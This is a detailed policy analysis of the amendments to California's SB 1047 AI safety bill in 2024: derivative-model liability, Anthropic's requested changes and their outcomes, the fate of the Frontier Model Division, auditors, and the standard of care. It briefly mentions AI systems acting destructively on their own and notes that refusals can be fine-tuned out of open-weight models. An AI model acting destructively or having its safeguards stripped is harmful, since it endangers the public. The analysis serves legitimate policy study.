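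Calvin explained the change with the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The original developer could be liable if the published model materially helped the criminal, but would not have caused or materially enabled the harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Calvin said the amendment confirmed existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

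The new wording partly restored the comparison between a world with covered models and one without them, which the privacy committee had removed in June. It avoided the stabbing-robot problem the committee had raised by keeping "caused" as a separate ground. A model that directly caused a disaster would still count, even if a person could have caused the same disaster by other means.

The amendment answered the most sweeping version of the open-weight objection, that a developer would be liable for any crime committed with a copy of its model. Mowshowitz stressed that the original developer would not be liable just because someone fine-tuned its model and used it to do harm. The model would have to make a material difference, and the developer would have to have failed to take reasonable care. But the amendment offered little reassurance to a developer whose model was better than the alternatives,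 as a frontier developer's might well be.

### Information an ordinary person could find

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its own June exception for publicly accessible information "imperfect" because the exception would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what users post. The committee said the exception also did not address online information that came from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

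The California Legislature's final text narrowed the exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. This partly addressed the staff's concern about AI-generated information, since a developer could no longer rely on another covered model giving the same answer. Calvin gave the example of a bioweapon made by combining obscure papers on viruses. Each paper might be public, but the resulting harm would still count if it took an expert to find and combine them.

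The exception protected a developer who published a model's weights if the model merely repeated information from a chemistry textbook. It did not cover a cyberattack that the model carried out itself, because the harm would come from the model's actions rather than from information it gave a user.

### What the original developer still answered for

The amendments removed the duty to shut down copies on other people's computers, but developers still had to consider what those people might do with the copies. In the final text, a developer's safety and security protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling such harm. The developer also could not release a model if it or its derivatives posed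 an unreasonable risk of such harm. None of these duties was limited to derivatives under the developer's control.

In the worked example, the company would have to consider, before publishing its model, what others could do to it with less than $22.5 million of fine-tuning. It would not have to guarantee the result, but it could not ignore a copy just because someone else had modified it. Its protocol would also have to address the possibility of someone using the model to create another covered model, even though someone else would be responsible for that new model.

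Liability for downstream harm remained the main objection after August. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the US House Science Committee, said the bill would harm open-source development "by applying liability to downstream use", as quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*. The amendments had narrowed that liability but had not met CalChamber's request to move it to the user who did the harm. Developers could not have moved it through a licence either, because the final text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

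## Anthropic's support-if-amended letter and what it obtained

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, proposed to base SB 1047 on liability for downstream harm and remove much of the rest. Most companies that complained about this liability wanted less of it. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which voted on the bill three weeks later. The letter took a formal "support if amended" position. Anthropic promised to support the bill if it got every change it requested, said it might or might not if it got only some, and refused to support the bill as it stood.

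Anthropic agreed with the bill's sponsors about the danger but disagreed with Wiener about what the state should do about it. Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter as the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that most existing AI systems could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that there was "a strong likelihood" they could in the near future. He meant both large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and systems that act destructively on their own. He also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, so regulation had to supply them.

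### Deterrence in place of prescription

Anthropic based its argument on its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The company's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. In July 2024 the policy was less than a year old, and Anthropic described it as the first of its kind in the industry. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had promised to publish similar frameworks.

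Anthropic had found its own policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It therefore accepted that the law should require such companies to have a safety and security protocol and describe it honestly to the public, and should give them a reason to make it effective. It called this the bill's "safety core".

Anthropic objected to the state judging what the protocol contained. Under the July text, a developer's tests had to be good enough to give reasonable assurance against catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance that no agency had yet written. The state could sue for large penalties if it found the protocol inadequate, even if nothing had gone wrong. Dempsey thought this might suit a mature industry, but in AI safety the best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". He saw a substantial risk that the bill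 and the agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that companies would then spend money and effort on measures that did not work. He added that the new Frontier Model Division would have a broad and vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models.

Anthropic proposed a different scheme:

1. A company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not dictate or enforce its contents.
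2. Before any harm occurred, the state would enforce only honesty and transparency, by making sure that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent whether they followed them.
3. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

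The letter's detailed list of changes would also have let the state act against a company that failed to implement its own protocol, and against imminent catastrophic risks to public safety.

Suppose two companies release similar models, but the second skips a test for biological misuse that most of the industry runs. As long as both publish and follow their protocols, and no catastrophe is imminent, the state can't sue either company. If a terrorist then uses the second company's model to make a weapon, the missing test becomes evidence against that company in court. Anthropic expected that fear of such a lawsuit would lead the company to add the test beforehand, and that best practice would emerge as companies revised their protocols.

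The third part of the scheme depends on the claim that AI developers, unlike laptop manufacturers, can in principle train their product to refuse to take part in destruction. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But it thought AI developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This argument contradicts the comparison with a word processor that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had made. It is more convincing for a company that runs its model on its own servers than for one that publishes the weights, since other people can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Anthropic did not discuss open-weight models in making this argument.

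### The offer to "honest skeptics"

Anthropic claimed its scheme should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril". Prescriptive rules make a developer pay for compliance whether or not the danger is real. Under a liability rule, its expected cost is roughly the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by what a court would make it pay. A company that puts the probability near zero should expect to pay almost nothing, while one that estimates a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion judgment should be willing to spend up to $10 million to remove that risk. Each company acts on its own estimate, so the Legislature does not have to decide which is right.

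If the argument works, people who disagree about AI risk could still agree on a law. But if the sceptic is wrong, other people also suffer the catastrophe, and their compensation depends on how much money the company has.

A company that thought AI catastrophes were fantasy could also reasonably expect to spend a good deal on defending lawsuits. Criminals can do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure with little help from AI, and the victims might still sue a wealthy AI developer. Anthropic was offering opponents such as CalChamber and the AI Alliance less regulatory oversight in exchange for the exposure to lawsuits that they were already fighting. Rejecting this bargain therefore didn't prove that an opponent's scepticism was insincere, or that the opponent was a sceptic at all.

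### Whether liability would come too late

Many people who worried most about AI catastrophes disliked the letter. The Nation (2024) quoted a researcher at a leading AI company whose safety colleagues seemed broadly supportive of SB 1047 and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". *Re*, an item-by-item critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a possible reason. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued a developer over a grossly inadequate testing plan before anyone was hurt. The critic called this the main way the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes proactively, and pointed out that some harms are hard to remedy afterwards. But the critic was unsure how often the state would have used this power well, and acknowledged that it could also have imposed unjustified costs.

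A commenter on the post pointed out that a court cannot take more from a company than it has. If a developer with assets *A* contributes to a catastrophe that does damage *H*, it can pay at most the smaller of the two. A precaution that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *d* is therefore worth *d* × *H* to the public but only *d* × min(*A*, *H*) to the developer.

In the commenter's example, the developer has $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay in full, so the threat of liability gives it the right incentive. If the damage is $400 billion, it can pay only one-eightieth. A precaution that cut the chance of the larger disaster by one percentage point would be worth $4 billion to the public and $50 million to the developer. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $100 million on it. The commenter concluded that the law must penalise the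 risk itself, as it penalises nuclear power plants for unsafe practices that never lead to an accident.

How much this matters depends partly on whether smaller disasters come before larger ones. The commenter allowed that several catastrophes of around $1 billion, months or years before a far larger one, might keep developers careful. If models' capabilities jumped suddenly, there would be no such warning. If a disaster destroyed a society, no court would be left to hear the case. The LessWrong critic said Anthropic's requests were not what one would expect from a company concerned mainly with existential risk.

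Another commenter objected to the timing, arguing that if extremely capable AI was two or three years away, the government had to start building expertise at once, because creating the necessary bodies would take another two or three years. Amodei's estimates in his August letter to Newsom support this complaint. He thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practice might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules.

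The best reply is that suing a developer over an inadequate protocol before any disaster helps prevent one only if officials or judges can recognise that the protocol is inadequate. Anthropic's trouble with its own policy suggests that this was hard even for specialists, and the company warned that detailed rules might end up "locking the industry in" to poor practices. Under Anthropic's scheme, officials could still have sued before a disaster if a company promised tests and then skipped them. Courts would face the same difficulty in judging protocols, however. The LessWrong critic thought they were less likely than the Division to fall under the industry's influence, but almost certain to lack experts in the field.

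Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between a company's assets and the damage it might cause. A third commenter suggested it, provided that insurers price safety practices accurately and that some catastrophes are small enough for insurers to survive. In August, Amodei named the regulation of insurance as one possible incentive, alongside private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. Anthropic had not put insurance on its July list, and the bill never required it.

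This reply deals with companies that lie or break their promises, but not with one that publishes a weak protocol and follows it. Amodei recognised the problem in August, when he wrote that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Only the threat of liability would restrain such a company, and that threat is weakest for the largest disasters. Anthropic's scheme was therefore well suited to harms between the bill's $500 million floor and the value of the company responsible. For larger harms, it needed insurance or officials with the power to challenge a weak protocol in advance.

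### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The letter lists six major changes and nine minor ones. Two of these fifteen items contain two requests each, so the table has seventeen rows. Each row compares a request with the text that the California Legislature passed. "Partly granted" means that the text moved towards the request but left out a substantial part of it.

| Request | Outcome | Final text |
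|---|---|---|
| **Major changes** | | |
| Before harm, enforce only the duty to have, publish and implement a protocol, honesty about it, and action on imminent catastrophic risk | Partly granted | Fines for breaking the safety duties require harm or imminent risk, but the Attorney General can seek an injunction over any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted | One of four factors that a court considers |
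| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted | No Division, though the Government Operations Agency inherits some of its tasks |
| Let the Agency raise the size thresholds | Partly granted | The Agency can move the operation counts up or down, but not the dollar floors |
| Delete the uniform pricing rules | Granted | No pricing rules |
| Delete customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Checks remain |
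| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused | Protection covers any breach of the developer's safety duties, and any model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| **Minor changes** | | |
| Expect less precision and reproducibility in test procedures | Partly granted | Developers record specific tests before release instead of before training, but still in enough detail for others to replicate them |
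| Remove a possible bar on outside testing before the developer has tested the model | Granted | Pre-release duties do not apply to reasonable evaluation |
| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Granted | Neither appears |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harm | Refused | No exclusion; the duties give way only where they strictly conflict with a federal contract |
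| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity remain |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the state | Partly granted | Developers publish a redacted copy, but also send it and a yearly compliance statement to the Attorney General |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly granted | Contractors can rely on the developer's internal reporting process, but still cannot silence or punish employees |
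| Make a fine-tuner a developer at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | A $10 million floor and an operation count, with no percentage |
| Replace deletion of weights with "full securing" | Partly granted | No mention of either |
| Extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | Refused | 72 hours |

Anthropic got five of its requests in full, seven in part and five not at all. The requests differed greatly in importance. Most of the letter's argument concerned the request in the first row, while several others would have changed only a few words.

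The pricing rules were the easiest to give up. They required developers that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a transparent and uniform price schedule, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis. Operators could still give discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. Anthropic wrote that the rules had nothing to do with catastrophe and might have unintended effects on the market. The LessWrong critic, who disputed many of Anthropic's other requests, agreed with this one. The critic guessed that the rules were meant to please Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, and feared that they would force a company with its own cluster to sell access to it. Calvin wrote that the rules were removed after start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended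 consequences.

Wiener kept the customer checks, which required a cluster operator to find out who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model, how they were paying and whether they intended to train one. Anthropic had asked for the whole section to be deleted, which would also have removed the operators' emergency shutdown duty. It argued that the checks duplicated federal requirements, but its letter did not name any. The LessWrong critic would have accepted the deletion only if the federal rules did not rest on an executive order that the next president could repeal.

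Anthropic said that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people handling the incident. This is a fair worry about a long report, but the final text does not prescribe what a report must contain, so a developer could probably have met the deadline with a short notice. Some incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, would also have been much harder to contain after 15 days.

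The whistleblower dispute was about what employees could tell the state. The final text protects employees who report a model they have reasonable cause to believe poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model is too small for the bill to cover and the employer has broken no law. Anthropic feared spurious complaints that would leak trade secrets or disrupt companies over matters barely related to catastrophe. The LessWrong critic shared the concern about leaks, but thought it strange to let a company forbid its staff to warn the Attorney General about a model they had reason to think dangerous. The final text limits the damage from a mistaken complaint by protecting disclosures to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner, who must remove confidential information before publishing a complaint.

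Anthropic had a better case on contractors. It pointed out that the July wording seemed to cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors, possibly hundreds of thousands of people. The August amendments removed the requirement that contractors set up their own reporting systems.

Anthropic proposed that courts be able to order the "full securing" of a model's weights instead of their deletion. The developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those under high security. Deletion is irreversible, and the weights may represent years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars. Calvin noted that the amended bill no longer named deletion or full shutdown as remedies. A judge could still have ordered either, because the final text allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

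Anthropic wanted the military exclusion so that a company would not be liable when the government used force lawfully. It also thought military AI should be debated at the federal level. Rejecting this request probably made little difference to developers. The final text defines critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have in California, so an American cyberattack on a foreign power grid would seldom have been covered. The clause on autonomous models applies only to conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, which excludes most lawful military action. The clause on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has no such limits, so the exclusion might have made a difference there.

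Anthropic's fine-tuning request would have shifted more responsibility onto companies like Anthropic. The original developer of a model that cost $1.4 billion would have stayed responsible for a copy until someone else spent $140 million, or 10 percent of that cost, fine-tuning it. Under the final text, responsibility would have passed at about $21 million, assuming 10^26 operations cost $70 million. The Legislature adopted Anthropic's $10 million floor but not the percentage.

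### How much was Anthropic's doing

Contemporaries gave Anthropic much of the credit or blame for the amendments. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic was behind many of the last amendments, and that a few of the big compromises weakened the bill's protections.

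However, Wiener had agreed to revisit two of the letter's main subjects five weeks before Anthropic sent it. On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure the bill's enforcement and expand whistleblower protections. Enforcement was therefore going to change without the letter, although the June commitment did not specify how. Anthropic later asked for narrower whistleblower protections, but the final text followed Wiener's promise more closely than the letter.

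Wiener accepted only part of Anthropic's central idea. The Nation reported on 15 August, the day the committee announced its amendments, that he was positive about the "bulk" of the proposals but reluctant to give up enforcement before harm entirely. The final text fits that description, since it narrowed the fines and kept the injunctions.

The letter's influence is clearest where Anthropic made specific requests. Anthropic named $10 million as a fine-tuning threshold on 23 July, ten days before Andreessen Horowitz brought up the cost of fine-tuning. Anthropic also asked that the quality of a developer's protocol count in deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care", and the final text includes that factor in almost the same words. The change to the timing of tests follows the letter closely too. Anthropic had explained that a developer cannot describe every later test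 before training starts, because training can last for months, and Calvin gave much the same reason for the amendment.

Credit for the broader changes is harder to assign. Other opponents had attacked the bill's criminal liability, and Calvin attributed the end of the Frontier Model Division to stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic's main complaint about the Division was instead that officials with a vague mandate and little experience would set the standards. Calvin's overview does not name Anthropic. Some of these ideas may also have come up in private talks before anyone put them in a letter.

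Anthropic therefore probably influenced the form of the August changes more than the decision to make them. Wiener had already committed to new enforcement rules, and Anthropic, which shared his view of the danger, gave him a detailed alternative. He used the parts that still left some power to act before a catastrophe.

### Amodei's letter of 21 August

Six days after the amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). That matches the table, where the requests granted in full balance those refused. Amodei judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain.

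He saw the requirement to adopt a protocol and be honest about it as a major improvement with very little downside. Some developers still had no protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also approved of tying liability to the quality of the protocol, and expected the bill to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, not only in more powerful models. He thought companies like his could manage the cost of compliance.

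Amodei's main doubt concerned the powers that had moved from the Division to the Government Operations Agency. The Agency's safety guidance would not bind developers, but its rules for auditors would, and auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. He worried that the state might end up prescribing safety practices through the auditors. He did not expect this, but he found the wording ambiguous enough to concern him. He also objected that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. He listed the customer checks, the short deadline for incident reports and the broad whistleblower protections as other problems the amendments had not addressed. He thought all these burdens would be manageable if the executive branch used its powers judiciously.

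Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic's July letter had promised support only in return for every amendment it requested, and it received fewer than a third of them in full. The usual interpretation, reflected in the title of Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), is that Anthropic cautiously supported the bill.

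He also explained why he thought the bill had drawn so much opposition. Experts disagreed partly because AI was advancing so fast that regulation was urgent, while methods of reducing the risk were changing too quickly for fixed rules. He added that the bill's proponents had underrated the harm done by unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". On this account, the opposition was largely about drafting, which is a natural conclusion given that Anthropic's own objections were about drafting. It does not account for opponents such as Chamber of Progress, which denied that the threats were real.

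Supporters of the bill made more use of another passage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they cited Anthropic's warning that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards the potential for serious misuse, which Amodei thought might come in as little as one to three years. That period runs from August 2025 to August 2027, counting from his letter, so it had not ended by October 2026. He was forecasting the potential for misuse, so the forecast could prove right without a catastrophe, and the relevant evidence from 2025 and 2026 is what models could help an attacker do.

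## The Frontier Model Division and the outside auditors

Before August, SB 1047 gave most of the day-to-day oversight of AI developers to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Legislature then removed the Division from the bill, moved its rulemaking power to the Government Operations Agency, sent most of the developers' filings to the Attorney General, and dropped several of the Division's other tasks. Private auditors, whom the February text had barely mentioned, became the main outside check on developers' compliance.

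### The office Wiener proposed

The bill's February text placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's own IT projects. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates of compliance, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have published anonymised reports of safety incidents and set up a system for accrediting outside auditors. It could not have sued or fined anyone, because only the Attorney General could enforce the bill.

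The Frontier Model Division would have had some tasks that were unusual for a regulator. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, these included confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing dangerous models without breaking antitrust law. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model, and appointed a committee to advise the governor on when to declare a state of emergency over AI.

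The Division's strongest power was to issue guidance. Under the February text, a developer that could not certify its model as safe had to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's. The developer's safety and security protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division set. Senate staff expected that most developers would be unable to certify their models, so the guidance would in practice have been binding.

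The Division could have charged developers fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a dedicated fund, which the Division could have spent only when the Legislature appropriated the money.

### The dispute over a new regulator

In April, CalChamber objected that the Division would be a new regulatory body with "an ambiguous and ambitious purview". It expected the Division to develop its own safety tests and benchmarks, which might conflict with federal rules. Its coalition told the Senate committee that it would be better to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body, finish its work first. Anthropic later objected to the Division's vague mandate too, and to its inexperience.

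Wiener replied that the bill was open-ended on purpose because the field was still changing, and nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines or even which organisations would write them. He argued that an office could keep up by revising its guidance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the language was arguably too vague, but wanted a stronger Division with more resources, because overseeing frontier models would take considerable technical skill. They also quoted a think tank's warning that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

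CalChamber saw the lack of settled safety standards as a reason to wait for the federal government, while the Senate staff saw it as a reason to start building expertise in California. Anthropic's point about experience was harder to answer, because the bill set no qualifications for the Division's staff and put them in a department that managed state computer projects. But the state could not gain that experience without hiring people to do the work, and waiting for federal standards would have helped only if they were in place before the danger arose.

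Cost was another objection. All seven members of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted on 6 May to put the bill on the suspense file for expensive bills, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). For a rough comparison, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, proposed in a later ballot measure, would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. The commission had different duties, so the Division might have cost much less. Even at $20 million a year, five developers splitting the cost equally would have paid $4 million each, or 4 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run that SB 1047 covered.

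### More power in June, and a board to control it

The Assembly's privacy committee expanded the Division's role on 20 June. Until then, the Division was only going to publish guidance, by July 2026, to help developers work out whether a model was covered or exempt. The committee's amendments would let it change the operation thresholds by regulation from 2027 and require it to accredit auditors, whom developers would now have to use.

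The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised that the Division would now decide whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. It therefore created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, and moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency. The governor would appoint three members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation. Each house of the Legislature would choose one more. The committee hoped this mix would keep the Division's work fair.

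The same amendments weakened the Division's guidance. Developers no longer had to implement it, only to "consider" it along with guidance from federal and other standard-setting bodies, and the Division could no longer add criteria to their protocols. The coalition led by CalChamber had called the old duty unworkable because developers could not tell which best practices and standards counted. The June change largely solved this problem, but the committee's analysis gives no reason for the change, so it can't be counted as a documented concession. When Anthropic objected to the Division in July, the Division therefore had more control than in February over who was covered, but less over what they had to do.

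Because the Division could change the thresholds, it might have extended the bill to start-ups. The committee replied that the Division could not change the $100 million floor. That was true for companies that trained their own models, but the June text had no dollar floor for fine-tuning. If the Division had lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^24, a start-up that spent $700,000 on fine-tuning a covered model would have become a developer with the full set of duties, assuming 10^26 operations cost $70 million.

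The Division would have needed scientific grounds for such a change, but it might have found some, since the committee had doubts about the fine-tuning threshold. The August amendments removed this risk with the $10 million floor, which, as Calvin pointed out, no government agency could change.

### Where the powers went in August

The table follows each of the Division's main tasks from the June text to the California Legislature's final text.

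| Division's task in June | Who had it in the final text |
|---|---|
| Change the operation thresholds | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Accredit auditors | Nobody, but the Agency makes binding rules for audits, with the Board's approval |
| Receive safety and security protocols | Attorney General, who receives a redacted copy and can demand the full one |
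| Receive yearly certificates of compliance | Attorney General, as "statements of compliance" |
| Review the certificates and publish a summary | Nobody |
| Receive incident reports | Attorney General |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Nobody |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Nobody |
| Draft model jury instructions | Nobody, but the bill lists factors for courts to consider |
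| Describe AI events that might justify a state of emergency | Nobody |
| Appoint an open-source advisory committee | Nobody, but the Board keeps an open-source member |
| Charge fees | Nobody |

Calvin described the thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors as the Division's three most important responsibilities. The amended bill kept all three but removed the staff who would have read developers' filings. The Attorney General would have received the filings but would have had no duty to review them and no specialist office to advise on whether a testing plan was good. In April, Senate staff had instead asked Wiener to increase the Division's resources.

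Removing the Division therefore did more to satisfy opponents who disliked bureaucracy than those who feared the state's influence over safety practices. The Agency's guidance could still include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, a phrase taken almost unchanged from the Division's mandate. However, the final text required this guidance to be, "at a minimum", consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute and the federal standards institute. This partly addressed CalChamber's concern about conflicting federal rules, but left California free to go further.

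By June, the bill told the Division to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, and how it compared with other companies' protocols, when drafting jury instructions. Both ideas reappeared in August among the factors for judging reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for the first in July, but it was already in the bill in another form.

Without the fees, the Agency and the Board would have depended on the state's ordinary budget. The Legislature scaled back the state's operation but moved its remaining cost from AI developers to taxpayers.

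### The nine-member Board

In June, Wiener had promised to work out the Board's structure in more detail. The final text increased its membership from five to nine. The governor would have appointed five members, again with Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members of any background.

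The Board no longer had a Division to direct, but the Agency's regulations and guidance could not take effect without the Board's approval. The Board was not very independent of the governor, who chose a majority of its members and could dismiss them at any time. The Agency was also part of the governor's administration.

The new seats partly answered Anthropic's complaint that the regulator lacked experience, since the June Board had no places reserved for experts in weapons, cybersecurity or AI safety. But none of the nine members had to have built a frontier model. Members also could not have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, which would exclude an employee with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. This rule avoided an obvious conflict of interest, but made it unlikely that anyone currently building frontier models would join. The industry's member would probably have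 come from a company too small for the bill to cover, or one that only used other companies' models.

The Board's approval mattered most for the thresholds, which the Agency had to update by January 2027 and every year after. If the Agency had missed the first deadline, the original operation counts would have stayed in force. The August amendments also slightly changed which models the Agency was to target, from those that posed "the greatest risk" to those that posed "significant risk", a wording that could justify covering more models. SB 53, the law Newsom signed in 2025, was more cautious. It lets the Department of Technology offer the Legislature guidance on whom the law should cover, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

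### Filing in public

Until August, the bill required a developer to send its full safety and security protocol to the Division, and an updated copy within ten business days of any change. The public would have seen only the Division's summaries and its anonymised incident reports. The final text required the developer to publish the protocol itself, with redactions, and to publish a new version within 30 days of a material change.

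A developer could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted protocol, which would have been exempt from California's public records law. Calvin expected the auditors, who would have had access to unredacted material, to help stop companies from abusing redactions.

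Outside researchers and rival companies would have gained most from this change. They could have compared protocols and pointed out missing tests, which they could not have done if the documents had stayed in the Division's files. The state would no longer have received full copies automatically, so an official would have had to suspect a problem before asking for the passage that revealed it. The public also lost the incident reports, because the final text did not require the Attorney General to publish them.

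### From optional audits to annual ones

Early versions of the bill left the use of outside auditors largely up to developers. Developers had to check that they were following their own protocols, including through third parties "as appropriate". In the text in print before the June hearing, the Division's accreditation scheme for auditors was "optional".

The Future of Life Institute had objected in the spring that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested that the Division either audit developers itself or certify independent auditors, whom developers would have to use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought that independent audits might be critical, and in June the Assembly's privacy committee chose the second option. From 1 January 2028, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor to use or release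 a covered model.

That power lasted less than two weeks. The bill's 3 July text deleted the certificate and instead required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor no longer needed the Division's accreditation. It had to report on the developer's compliance and internal controls, list any violations and recommend improvements. But the developer could release a model without waiting for the report, so the audit was less likely to delay or prevent a release, including a dangerous one.

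The California Legislature's final text kept the annual audit but moved its start date two years earlier, to 1 January 2026. The text also required developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Calvin's overview of the August amendments describes other changes to the audits but does not mention the earlier start date, which made the bill stricter.

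The Agency's binding rules for audits were not due until January 2027, so in the first year auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", even though Anthropic thought the best practices for safety itself were still being researched. The developer would also have chosen its own auditor and presumably paid the fee, which would have given the auditor a reason to be lenient. Accreditation might have countered this by letting the state exclude auditors with a poor record. Without it, the auditors' independence would have depended on the Agency's future rules and the threat of fines.

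The final text barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. It allowed fines of apparently up to $50,000 for a first violation, and up to $10 million for a group of related violations, even if no one had been harmed. However, the clause on fines mistakenly cites the developer's duty to publish the audit report instead of the ban on misrepresentation. The mistake would probably not have protected a dishonest auditor, because the clause also covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly break the other audit provisions, and a knowing misrepresentation would do so.

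### Whether rules for auditors would bind developers

Amodei's remaining worry in August was that the Agency might use its rules for auditors to prescribe safety practices. For example, it could tell auditors to report any developer that had not run a particular test for biological misuse. The developer would have no direct legal duty to run the test, but if it refused, its auditor would have to report that it had not taken reasonable care. The developer would then have to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Attorney General could use the finding in court. Most companies would therefore run the test, even if their own researchers thought it useless.

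The final text gave developers some protection against this. The rules were supposed to ensure "the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process", so a developer could have argued that a rule about the content of safety tests went beyond the Agency's powers. The Board could also have refused to approve such a rule. But the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and an auditor could hardly judge "reasonable care" without some idea of which tests a careful developer would run. Without guidance from the Agency, each auditor would have had to decide that for itself.

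Amodei therefore had reason to worry about the wording. Before August, according to Calvin, the Division could only issue guidance that auditors were free to ignore. The Agency that replaced it could issue binding rules for them.

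## From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Under SB 1047's final text, auditors and courts would have had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Wiener had already replaced a more demanding standard in June, and he adopted this one in August. Commentators disagreed about whether the August change weakened the bill, which depends partly on what California law already required of AI developers.

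### What each version required

In the California Legislature's February text, the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability applied to the safety certification, and the tests in a developer's safety and security protocol had to be strong enough to meet it too. The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysed for the first hearing, kept this wording.

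On 5 June Wiener replaced these words with "provide reasonable assurance", which, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The February text had already required the protocol to give reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either avoid producing a hazardous model or have safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harm. The June amendment extended this standard to the tests and to the limited duty exemption.

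| Version (2024) | Operative words | What a developer had to show |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Evidence that ruled the capability out, with a margin for safety |
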